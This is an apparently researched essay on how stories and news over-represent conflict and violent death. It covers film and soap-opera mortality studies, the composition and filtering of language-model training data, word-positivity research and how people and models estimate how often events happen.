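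Japanese teachers often illustrate the form with a verse that begins with the daughters of a thread merchant in Osaka. The second line gives their ages, sixteen and fourteen. The third turns to feudal lords, who kill with bows and arrows, and in the fourth, the daughters kill with their eyes. Nobody in the verse wants anything or opposes anybody, though the joke does depend on the mention of killing. The verse works because the third line seems unrelated to the others until the fourth connects them.

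Longer works in the kishōtenketsu form are less peaceful. Nelson Literary Agency's *Kishotenketsu and Non-Western Story Structures* (2022) gives several novels and films as examples, including Emily St. John Mandel's *Station Eleven*, in which a pandemic kills most of humanity, and *Spirited Away*, in which a girl has to work for a witch who has turned her parents into pigs. The encyclopedia article *Kishōtenketsu* names the film *Parasite*, which ends in a stabbing at a garden party, and notes that works in this form often contain conflict. The form doesn't require conflict, though, and people also use it to organise essays and arguments, so it is better understood as a way of arranging material than as a rule about what the material should be.

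Sayaka Murata's *Convenience Store Woman*, also on the agency's list, is a better test because its subject is a quiet good, contentment with routine. Keiko is 36 and perfectly content working in a shop, where she follows a manual. Murata makes this routine worth reading about by having other people try to take it away, mostly relatives and friends who think she ought to have a husband or a proper career.

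The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin objected more broadly, in her 1980s essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction", to treating struggle as the whole of a story. She noted that early people in many places lived mainly on plants they gathered, but the hunters came home with the exciting stories. She suggested thinking of a novel as a bag that holds people and things in relation to one another, which can include conflict without having conflict as its purpose. Le Guin conceded that it's hard to tell a gripping tale about picking wild oats, and her own novels contain prisons and wars.

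Realist novelists have written a good deal about ordinary life. Baroni reports that Ryan contrasts popular fiction, which relies on eventful plots, with a literary tradition that often makes art from what is barely worth telling. In Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, a woman spends a day preparing for a party, and Woolf gives space to flowers, shop windows and passing moods that a thriller would leave out. But on the same day a traumatised soldier kills himself, and the news reaches the party.

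Whether stories need conflict depends partly on what the word means. Plenty of stories have no combat. Most have conflict in the broader sense that something stands in the way of what a character wants, though short stories can work without it. It is harder to write a story in which nothing departs from what the reader expects.

| Work | Breach | Conflict | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Station Eleven* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
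| *Spirited Away* | Yes | Yes | Some |
| *Mrs Dalloway* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Convenience Store Woman* | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| The merchant's daughters | Yes | No | No |
| *Goodnight Moon* | No | No | No |

*Goodnight Moon*, a picture book by Margaret Wise Brown, is a series of goodnights to the things in a young rabbit's bedroom. It has been popular with parents for decades, but they read it to send children to sleep, so its lack of tension is an advantage.

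A plot can also be built on very small troubles. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) collects stories from an OpenAI model in which conflicts are minor and romance is almost absent. A corpus of only gentle stories would contain fewer stabbings than one full of Freytag's tragedies, but it would still under-represent evenings like Joan's, because a twist also has to depart from what usually happens.

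### How people die in films and soap operas

Researchers can measure how far fiction departs from life by comparing causes of death, as they can with news. In *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death*, Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2024) used Cinemorgue, a wiki where volunteers record how actors' characters die. They wrote a program to search its short descriptions for words linked to the leading causes of death in the United States, then compared 59,909 film deaths with the country's official figures for 2021.

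| Cause | Share of film deaths | Share of US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1% | 19.6% |
| Cancer | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| Accidents | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Suicide | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anything outside the leading causes | 92.4% | 24.9% |

Heart disease and cancer together caused about 37% of American deaths but less than 2% of those in films. Suicide was nearly three times as common in films as in life. The other leading diseases were rarer in films too, and the program found no film deaths from diabetes.

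Beauregard and colleagues also concluded that films over-represent accidents, which seems to contradict the table. Their conclusion holds only without the last row. Among deaths that the program could assign to a leading cause, accidents made up 27% in films and 8% in life. As a share of all deaths, accidents were only a third as common in films as in life.

The last row is so large because it includes homicide, which was not among the leading causes the program looked for. The researchers did not count homicides separately, but shootings, stabbings and monsters probably account for much of the 92%. The category may also contain accidents the program missed because their descriptions didn't use an expected word.

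Cinemorgue has its own reporting bias, because people who enjoy cataloguing film deaths are probably more likely to record a beheading than an off-screen stroke. The wiki also covers films of every period and from many countries, while the official figures come from one country in a year when COVID-19 caused about 12% of deaths. The researchers, who were mainly interested in differences between men and women, also dropped 8,626 entries, about 13%, because software could not guess a gender from the actor's name. These problems make the exact shares unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why heart disease is almost twenty times as common in the official figures as on the wiki.

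A list of deaths can't show how dangerous it is to be a fictional character, because it leaves out everyone who survives. Soap operas make that calculation possible, since they follow a known cast for years. In 1997 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a study of soap-opera deaths by Tim Crayford, Richard Hooper and Sarah Evans. They calculated a standardised mortality ratio, which compares the number of deaths in a group with the number one would expect among people of the same age and sex:

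standardised mortality ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

A ratio of 100 would mean that characters died at the same rate as everyone else. For *EastEnders*, the ratio was 771, so characters died at nearly eight times the normal rate. The number of deaths was small, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 415 to 1,127, but even the bottom of that range is about four times the normal rate. Across the soaps that Crayford and his colleagues studied, deaths were almost three times as likely as expected to have violent causes.

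A taste for drama may not be the only reason soap opera characters die so often. When an actor leaves, the writers have to get rid of the character, and a death is final, but they could have the character move to Australia instead. *EastEnders* characters were about twice as likely to die as similar characters in *Coronation Street*, so the writers have some choice. Soap operas are also meant to depict ordinary streets, which makes so many deaths more surprising than they would be in a war film.

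### Measuring the shape of a plot

Two large studies tested whether stories rise and fall as the theorists describe. Danforth and Dodds, who later worked on the film study, published an analysis with Andrew Reagan and others in 2016. It covered 1,327 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. For each overlapping stretch of 10,000 words in a book, their program averaged the happiness scores that people had given to individual words, such as a high score for "laughter" and a low one for "death". The averages formed a curve for each book, which the researchers called its emotional arc.

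Most of the curves resembled one of six simple shapes, none of which was flat. One shape rose throughout and another fell throughout. Two changed direction once, either falling and then rising or rising and then falling. The last two changed direction twice, either rising, falling and rising again, as in *Cinderella*, or falling, rising and falling again.

This is weaker evidence against contented books than it appears. The researchers subtracted each book's average score before comparing shapes, so the arcs don't show whether a book is happy or miserable overall. A calm novel with slight changes of mood could fit one of the shapes as well as a tragedy could. The scores are also based on words rather than events, so a cheerful conversation about a murder might raise the curve. The study does support the idea that fortunes in stories both rise and fall, since three of the six shapes end on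 a rise.

In a 2020 study, Ryan Boyd, Kate Blackburn and James Pennebaker looked more directly for tension. They divided about 40,000 novels, film scripts and other stories into five equal parts and counted different kinds of words in each. Articles and prepositions, which help to set a scene, were most common at the start. Words connected with working things out, such as "think" and "because", became more common as the story went on and then declined towards the end. The researchers took these words as a sign of "cognitive tension", which arises when characters struggle to make sense of a problem.

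This pattern fits Freytag's rise and fall, but it would fit a story about a couple puzzling over a letter as well as one about two armies fighting. It supports the idea that stories need a problem, but doesn't show whether they need a fight. The pattern is also an average, and stories that followed it more closely were no more popular than the others, which weakens the case for using Freytag's pyramid as a recipe. About 20,000 factual texts, including science journalism and US Supreme Court opinions, showed different patterns, so the curve isn't common to all long writing.

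### Romance, rescue and the happy ending

Fiction exaggerates good things as well as bad ones. Bruner's examples of standard story types include a boy wooing a girl and a bully getting his comeuppance. Readers of romance novels expect the couple to end up together, and readers of detective stories expect to learn who did it. In real life, couples often separate and police leave many cases unsolved. The evidence for this exaggeration is mainly the conventions of the genres, because counts of rescues and solved murders in fiction are harder to find than counts of deaths.

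Most dramatic goods need a harm to go with them. A rescue requires danger, justice requires a crime, and even a romance needs something to keep the couple apart. A writer who wants more heroism in a story will generally have to add more catastrophe, so dramatic goods and harms tend to increase together. Safety and companionship don't require a harm, but they get less space in stories than the goods that do.

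Stories with happy endings spend far more words on the characters' efforts to reach contentment than on the contentment itself. Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* spends sixty chapters on the year or so before Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy marry, and covers the marriage in the short final chapter. Fairy tales are briefer still, covering several decades in a single statement that everyone lived happily ever after.

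George Orwell thought this was more than a convention. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published under the pseudonym John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in December 1943, he argued that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. His main example was the Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. He thought their Christmas dinner was convincing because they are poor and usually have too little to eat, and because Christmas comes only once a year.

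Orwell claimed that descriptions of permanent happiness had all failed. He compared the inventors of Utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, dirt or disease, but hardly anybody wanted to live there. Jonathan Swift wrote brilliantly about human folly in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the creatures he admired, the wise and peaceful horses called Houyhnhnms, were dreary. Preachers could terrify a congregation with Hell, but had little to say about Heaven except jewels and hymns.

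Orwell's evidence was his own reaction to the books, and other readers may like Wells's garden suburbs more than he did. He also picked hard cases. Perfect, endless happiness is harder to describe than an ordinary pleasant day, and he said little about ordinary contentment. A life that makes dull reading isn't necessarily a bad one, and Orwell did not claim that it was. He wanted a world in which Scrooge's dividends and Tiny Tim's illness were both unthinkable, even though nobody could have written *A Christmas Carol* about such a world.

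If Orwell was even partly right, the most convincing descriptions of the good things in a quiet life will tend to appear next to their opposites. The Cratchits' dinner is an ordinary pleasure, a family eating together at home, and Dickens surrounded it with pawnshops, low wages and a sick child.

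## How much news and fiction training data contains, and how positive its language is

News and fiction are full of conflict and crisis, but they can affect a language model only to the extent that they appear in its training data. In the best-documented sample of web text, news articles make up 9% and creative writing about 2%. Most of the rest is blogs, shop pages, forums, reference material and instructions. Pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones in every large corpus that researchers have checked for this, across ten languages.

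### What web pages contain

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, classified pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that supplies most of the text for open language models. After removing junk and duplicates, they had 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They gave each page one of 24 topics, such as religion or health, and one of 24 formats, such as a tutorial or a product page. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest.

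The table groups their formats.

| Kind of page | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages and user reviews | 13.4% |
| Comment sections and question-and-answer forums | 9.1% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Reference, academic writing and data | 8.4% |
| Essays, memoirs, obituaries and long journalism | 6.6% |
| Tutorials, help pages and technical documentation | 5.4% |
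| Creative writing | 1.9% |
| Everything else, such as menus of links, press releases and spam | 23.4% |

Creative writing includes poems and song lyrics as well as stories, so prose fiction is less than 1.9% of the text. The figure is also uncertain because the small program can mislabel pages. Where the large model was confident about a page's format, the small program gave the same label 92% of the time, but only about 80% in the worst category. If the program mislabeled 1% of the pages in other formats as creative writing, those pages would make up about half of the category.

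By topic, crime and law account for 3.1% of the text and entertainment for 8.1%. These figures can't be added to those in the table, because a newspaper's report of a trial counts both as a news article and as crime and law. Entertainment covers music, films, television and celebrities, so it includes a lot of writing about fiction, such as arguments about how a series ended.

Blogs make up twice as much of the training data as news and creative writing combined. Bloggers also have to keep readers interested, so they probably leave out most uneventful days, but they have no editor, and many write about everyday subjects such as gardening.

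Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the mixtures of text used to train their leading models, so nobody outside these companies knows how much news or fiction Claude, GPT or Gemini learned from. Wettig and colleagues mention two partial clues: Meta briefly described reducing over-represented kinds of web text for Llama 3, and other researchers have inferred a private mixture from a model's rules for splitting text into tokens.

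The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the mixtures of data it trains on. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the 5.9 trillion tokens used in the main stage of pretraining the institute's Olmo 3 models. Web pages supplied 76.1% of them, academic documents 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. There was no separate source of news or novels, so nearly all of both must have come from the web pages. If those pages had the same make-up as Wettig and colleagues' sample, news and creative writing would be about 8% of all the tokens. The true figure may well be lower, since the developers gave extra weight to science and software.

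### Books and newspapers as separate sources

Developers used to rely more on collections of books. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined BookCorpus, which helped to train Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. It consisted of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. Romance made up 26.1% of the books, compared with 16.0% of everything listed on the site in 2021. Fantasy made up 13.6%, thrillers, mysteries, horror and vampire stories together made up 21%, and "Literature" made up 3.0%.

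BookCorpus supposedly contained 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Six of them appeared five times each, which has much the same effect on training as giving them five times the weight, although nobody seems to have intended this.

BookCorpus contains many vampire stories, but the whole collection is under a billion words, equal to roughly 0.02% of the text used for Olmo 3. Its genres are therefore poor evidence of what current models are trained on.

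Copyright can increase the share of news in a corpus. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of text that developers can use legally, includes 199.3 billion tokens from old American newspapers and 110.8 billion from French ones, compared with 82.2 billion from public-domain American books. In *The German Commons* (2025), which is also openly licensed, news makes up 79% of the tokens in medium-length documents and 63% in long ones.

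### How cleaning the data changes the balance

Developers throw away most of the text they collect. For Olmo 3, they started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, foreign languages and garbled text removed about 85% of them, and deduplication (removing copies and near-copies) then cut the remainder by three-quarters.

Deduplication matters for news because newspapers reprint one another's articles. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a corpus of 21.7 million Swedish articles from the publisher Bonnier News, whose publications often share content. Filtering and deduplication together reduced it by nearly a third. In *The German Commons*, deduplication removed only 2.7% of the text, mostly from web pages and news.

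Removing duplicate articles reduces how often a corpus mentions events that many outlets cover with the same agency report. If 200 websites print one report of a plane crash, a deduplicated corpus may contain it only once, but it keeps all 200 accounts if 200 journalists each write their own.

Many developers then use a quality filter, a program that scores each page and keeps those with the highest scores. Wettig and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, with DCLM-fasttext, which scores them for resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

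| Share of the text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Family, friends and social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The DCLM-fasttext filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing and more than halved the share of news, so the filtered text contained more creative writing than news. The designers of these filters wanted useful training data and weren't trying to make it more or less dramatic.

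The FineWeb-Edu filter reduced the amount of text for every category in the table, but it cut text on social life (family and friends) by almost three-quarters and text on crime and law by less than a third. The ratio of crime and law text to social life text therefore rose from about two-thirds to 1.7.

### Changing the weights

Developers can also decide how often each kind of text appears in training. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the mixture, developed while the Allen Institute was building Olmo 3. The method trains many very small models on different mixtures, fits an equation that predicts test scores from the mixture, and selects the mixture with the best predicted scores. The 52 tests cover mathematics, programming and question answering.

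In one experimental mixture, the weight of web pages on crime and law fell from 2.7% to 1.0%, politics from 9.8% to 3.5%, and entertainment from 7.1% to 5.6%. Quieter subjects fell too, with social life going from 3.5% to 1.9% and home and hobbies from 2.0% to 1.8%. Mathematical web pages rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. Crime and law fell more than social life did, the reverse of what happened with FineWeb-Edu, so optimising for usefulness doesn't consistently make text about people more or less dramatic.

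A simple calculation shows how weights affect the dramatic share, meaning the proportion of text that describes dramatic goods and harms. Suppose a developer has 950 billion tokens of web pages, 10% of them dramatic, and 50 billion tokens of novels, 60% of them dramatic. (These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.) For each source *i*, let *tᵢ* be its number of tokens, *dᵢ* its dramatic share and *kᵢ* the number of times the model reads it. The dramatic share of the mixture is

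*D* = Σ *kᵢtᵢdᵢ* ÷ Σ *kᵢtᵢ*

If the model reads everything once, *D* is (95 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 12.5%. Now suppose the developer decides that novels are high-quality text and repeats them four times:

*D* = (95 + 120) ÷ (950 + 200) = 18.7%

Repetition on this scale is realistic. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the worst 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the best 5% seven times.

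The developer could then add 500 billion tokens of computer code, which contains no drama that a reader would recognise. That lowers *D* to 215 ÷ 1,650, or 13.0%, close to its original value. But the dramatic share of the rest of the text is still 18.7%, and that figure probably matters more for what a model learns about human values, because code contains hardly anything about how people live.

### The Pollyanna hypothesis

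In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often and more widely than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. Their evidence came from small studies in different cultures.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They assembled 24 corpora in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Russian. The sources were books, news, social media, web pages, song lyrics, and film and television subtitles. They took the most common words from each corpus, about 10,000 for each language, and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). Fifty people rated each word, producing about five million ratings.

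In all 24 corpora, the median word scored above the neutral 5 for happiness. Common and less common words had similar scores, with the average typically falling by only about 0.1 over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking.

This is the best evidence that written language is not gloomy, and it covers news and subtitles, where one would most expect gloom. It is also consistent with Upworthy's headlines, which contain slightly more positive words than negative ones.

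### Objections to the method

The raters saw each word alone, so the method ignores context. It gives "happy" the same score even in "not happy", and it gives only one score to a word with several meanings. English-speaking raters took "lying" to mean telling lies, while the Spanish translation means lying down. When Dodds and colleagues applied their scores to *Moby Dick*, they left out "cried" and "Coffin", because in the novel "cried" usually means "shouted" and "Coffin" is a common surname on Nantucket.

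Raters might also have used the top half of the scale because they were polite or cheerful, which would make every language look happier than it is. The scores for dull words are some evidence against this. "The" averaged 4.98, almost exactly neutral, so the raters weren't simply marking every word up.

The result about frequency is more disputed. In a 2015 letter to the journal that published the study, David Garcia and two colleagues argued that the relationship between a word's happiness rating and its frequency varies across languages. If they are right, pleasant words may be used more often in some languages than in others, but the medians would still be above 5.

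Those medians also count each word once, so in a list of 5,000 words, "the" has no more influence than a word that writers use a thousand times less often. The finding is therefore mainly about vocabulary, and it applies to running text only to the extent that a word's happiness rating doesn't depend on how often it is used.

Dodds and colleagues wrote that the positive bias belongs to language as a whole, that particular texts can be negative, and that bad states may still be more salient. They also traced the emotional arcs of *Moby Dick*, *Crime and Punishment* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, leaving out fairly neutral words to get a clearer signal. The scores fell below neutral in places. They ended low for the first two novels and high for the third, which matches how the stories end. The last tenth of *Moby Dick* had more words like "missing", "shot" and "die" than the first quarter.

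### Pleasant words about unpleasant events

The sentence "The kind old doctor smiled, poured his wife a glass of her favourite wine, and waited for the poison to work" describes a murder or an attempted murder, but only one of its 21 words is clearly unpleasant. If a program scores "kind", "smiled", "favourite" and "wine" at 7.5 each and "poison" at 2, and leaves out the more neutral words, the average is (4 × 7.5 + 2) ÷ 5, or 6.4, which is well on the happy side of neutral.

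A program that averages the scores of single words can also make the opposite mistake and rate a description of comfort or safety as negative. It would rate "Nothing hurt, nobody was ill, and she was no longer afraid" as miserable because the sentence contains "hurt", "ill" and "afraid".

A corpus can therefore have pleasant vocabulary and still contain far more murder than life does. Dodds and colleagues measured how pleasant words feel, while counts of deaths in newspapers and films measure how often a subject appears, so the two results are compatible. Even in a crime novel, most of the words describe ordinary activities such as driving, talking and making coffee.

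The psychologist Christian Unkelbach and his colleagues Hans Alves and Alex Koch argue that good things are more frequent than bad things and more alike, which might also help explain why the two look so different in text. Many qualities have one good range with a bad range on either side. A healthy body temperature, for example, is within about a degree of 37°C, but a person can be dangerously hot or dangerously cold, and for many different reasons.

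If this is right, writers often use a few general words such as "nice" and "lovely" because they can describe many good experiences. Bad experiences need more specific words, and each is more likely to give the reader new information. This would explain how text can have a mostly positive vocabulary and still describe many different bad events. *Positivity of the English language* (2011), an earlier study from Dodds's group, likewise found no conflict between its result and evidence that negative emotions are more potent and diverse.

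If accounts of good days resemble one another more than accounts of bad days do, deduplicating training data might remove more of the accounts of good days. The effect is probably small, because developers mostly look for documents or long passages that are nearly identical, and two people's accounts of a pleasant weekend rarely match for a whole paragraph.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies shows how much text describes uneventful contentment. One would look for it under home and hobbies, food, and social life, which together make up 14.3% of Wettig and colleagues' sample, but pages on these topics may instead advertise furniture or give advice on divorce. Scores for how pleasant words are don't help much, since words for special occasions, such as "wedding" and "holiday", are as pleasant as any words for ordinary life.

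If Joan, the retired bus driver, had blogged about her soup and her quiz show, the page would probably count as a personal blog about food, and its words would score a little above neutral. Neither the category nor the score would show that she had a nice, uneventful evening.

Researchers could measure this with existing tools. Wettig and colleagues described their categories in ordinary English and had a language model apply them, and they suggest the same approach would work for other classifications. Researchers could ask a model whether anything eventful happens in a passage and whether the people in it are content. The passages would have to be short, because writers often mention contentment in only half a sentence.

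## What people and language models come to believe about how often things happen

Newspapers greatly over-represent dramatic deaths, but people's estimates of what kills others mostly don't share this slant. People appear to rely more on deaths among those they know than on deaths in the news. A language model in pretraining has only text to learn from. It can still learn how many homicides happen each year, because governments publish the figure, but they don't publish how many evenings people spend contented.

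### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, showed people pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and how many times more. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Eugene, Oregon. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

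In another experiment, the researchers told a group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
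| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Flood | about 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Tornado | about 90 | 688 | 36 |

Heart disease killed 39 times as many people as homicide, but in the group's estimates the ratio was about three. Some of this error had nothing to do with drama. People overestimated deaths from nearly all the rare causes and underestimated deaths from nearly all the common ones, including homicide.

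To separate the effect of drama from this general tendency, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted people's estimates from the true frequencies. People's estimate was 2.1 times the predicted value for homicide and about a third of it for diabetes. Psychologists who say that people in this study overestimated homicide mean that people guessed higher for homicide than for equally common causes. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted these deviations better than any other single measure the researchers tried, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in two groups.

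Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the same researchers, published a study of newspapers in 1979. It found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*. Diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide did, by Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, so there were roughly 280 times as many articles per homicide as per death from disease.

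These results became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. According to this account, newspapers report murders, and readers remember the reports and conclude that murder is common.

The original researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and added the only two later studies he could find that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for most of the same causes. One was German, with 45 participants, and the other Swiss, with 85.

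For each study, Pachur ranked the causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and put every ranking on a scale from 0 for the rarest cause to 1 for the most common. A cause's media rank minus its actual rank shows how far the media distorted its place. Dramatic causes scored 0.256 higher than undramatic ones on this measure, which is about ten places in a list of 41. For people's estimates the gap was 0.032, or little more than one place, and the data fitted better with no real difference. The familiar pattern, in which people overestimate dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, appeared only in the 1978 data.

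People's estimates tracked the number of deaths they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. Once Pachur controlled for these recalled deaths and for the true frequencies, media coverage did not help predict the estimates. Relying on such recall may be sensible, since deaths in people's social circles matched the national ranking somewhat better than media coverage did.

Ranks are a crude measure, because someone who overestimates the number of homicides fivefold might still rank homicide correctly. Pachur's result therefore undermines the claim that people absorb the newspaper's order of importance, but it doesn't show that they know the numbers. People seem to discount examples from the media, which they can do because they have other examples to use.

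### Television and fear of crime

George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, began a much larger body of work on the same question in the 1970s. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as more like the world on television. Museum.tv's *Audience Research* reports that crime was at least ten times as common in prime-time programmes as in real life, and that they showed five or six acts of physical violence an hour.

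Gerbner compared heavy and light television viewers of similar backgrounds and counted how many in each group gave the "television answer" to a factual question. A First Look, a website that accompanies a communication textbook, reports that heavy viewers thought 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, an attitude Gerbner called the mean world syndrome.

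People who watch more television are slightly more likely to believe that the world resembles what television shows. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covered 406 independent samples from five decades of research and found an average correlation of 0.107 between viewing and such beliefs. Viewing would then account for only about 1% of the variation in these beliefs between people. The correlation changed little over the decades, even though television changed enormously.

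Researchers still disagree about what causes the correlation. Someone who lives on a dangerous street may stay in at night, watch more television and be more afraid of crime, without television causing the fear. Researchers also disagree about which programmes matter. In 1997 Chiricos, Eschholz and Gertz found that Floridians who watched television news or listened to radio news were more afraid of crime, which suggests that the type of programme matters. But the meta-analysis found a stronger effect for total viewing than for any particular genre.

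*Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* measured violence in popular American dramas each year from 1972 to 2010 and looked for matching changes in national public opinion, instead of comparing individual viewers. More violence in the dramas predicted more fear of crime, even after the researchers accounted for the national crime rate. It did not predict any change in how much crime people thought there was in their area.

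This evidence is also correlational, and much else changed in those 39 years. But it fits Pachur's finding and suggests that drama can make people more frightened without changing how often they think things happen. Dramatic text could affect a model in the same way.

### What predicting the next word teaches

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies in text. Take some opening words *c*, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of cases in the training text in which *c* continues with the word *x*. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to *x*. The model's average penalty after *c* is

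*L* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

This penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p* for every word. The real-world frequency of the event does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the words "When she got home, her husband was" appear 1,000 times in a corpus, and the next word is "dead" in 300 of them. (The numbers are invented.) A model that gives "dead" a probability of 0.3 receives a penalty of 1.2 (using natural logarithms) each time the word appears. In real life, husbands are almost never dead when their wives get home. But a model that gave "dead" a more realistic probability, such as 0.00001, would receive a penalty of 11.5, and training would push it towards the storytellers' frequency of 0.3.

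The same formula applies to every other kind of text. After "The number of homicides in the United States in 2023 was", the best prediction is the published number, because that is what usually comes next. A model can, without contradiction, predict that the husband in a story is dead and also correctly state how few husbands are murdered. It has learned what people write in novels and in reports, and its answer depends partly on which one the question resembles.

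A statistic has to appear in the text often enough for the model to learn it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's minimum error rate depends on the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many pages mention it. Reporting bias can therefore affect statistics as well as events, since people repeat the national murder rate far more often than the number of people who stayed home on a given day.

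Asking a model directly for a probability may also give a better estimate than reading it from the model's predictions. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked models multiple-choice questions about people described in US Census data and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. These probabilities were often badly calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 30% chance, for example, happened much more or less often than 30% of the time. Base models were underconfident and post-trained models were overconfident. When the researchers asked post-trained models to state the probability in words, calibration improved substantially. The questions covered only ordinary census facts, so the result doesn't show how models judge murders or plane crashes.

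### Which events models treat as likely

The early evidence was discouraging, but it came from models that are now very old. In 2020, Shwartz and Choi found language models that overestimated very rare events. These models exaggerated a bias already in their training text, and most had only a few hundred million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Larger models did better on colours than small ones. Writers mention "green bananas" more often than "yellow bananas" because everybody knows that bananas are yellow, and the small model RoBERTa completed a sentence about most bananas with "green". In 2022 Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on objects with one typical colour. After five examples, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the right colour 82% of the time. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in books was right 44% of the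 time. The largest models also agreed more closely with human judgements than with the counts from books.

Colours may be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues point out that black means much the same thing on a shoe as on a horse, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look very different, so what a model learns about "before" from one is harder to apply to the other. The same is probably true of knowledge about how people spend an evening.

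Kauf and colleagues tested events more directly, using 1,215 pairs of sentences. They checked whether five models, released between 2018 and 2023, gave a higher probability to the more plausible sentence in each pair. The models nearly always did so when the other sentence described something impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They did so less reliably when both events could happen, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", but still did better than chance.

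Language models can give an impossible event a higher probability than a possible one when the words describing it are closely related. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible but ends with a word more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

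A base model's score for a sentence depends on the sentence's vocabulary and style as well as on how likely the event is. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested prediction rather than asking the models questions, so a model that fails the parking-ticket example might still answer correctly if asked whether brakes can write a ticket. Neither experiment compared dramatic events with quiet ones.

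The obvious experiment would be to give current models Lichtenstein and colleagues' list and compare the answers with official statistics. Nobody seems to have published one. Several recent tests come close:

- *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of the availability heuristic, but the researchers put a recent example of the event into the prompt and measured how far the model's estimate moved. This shows the effect of the prompt and not of the training text.
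- *CogBias* (2026) also has an availability category. It suggests that models may overweight information that is frequent or striking in their training data, which is the right hypothesis, but it draws on earlier research for this.
- *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models expressed far more concern than people do about risks to health and morality. When questions turned to taking risks, the models were often less cautious than people. Concern about a risk is also different from a belief about how often it happens.
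- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models, whose average estimate was 10.2%. Newer models agreed with one another more closely but did not give higher figures.

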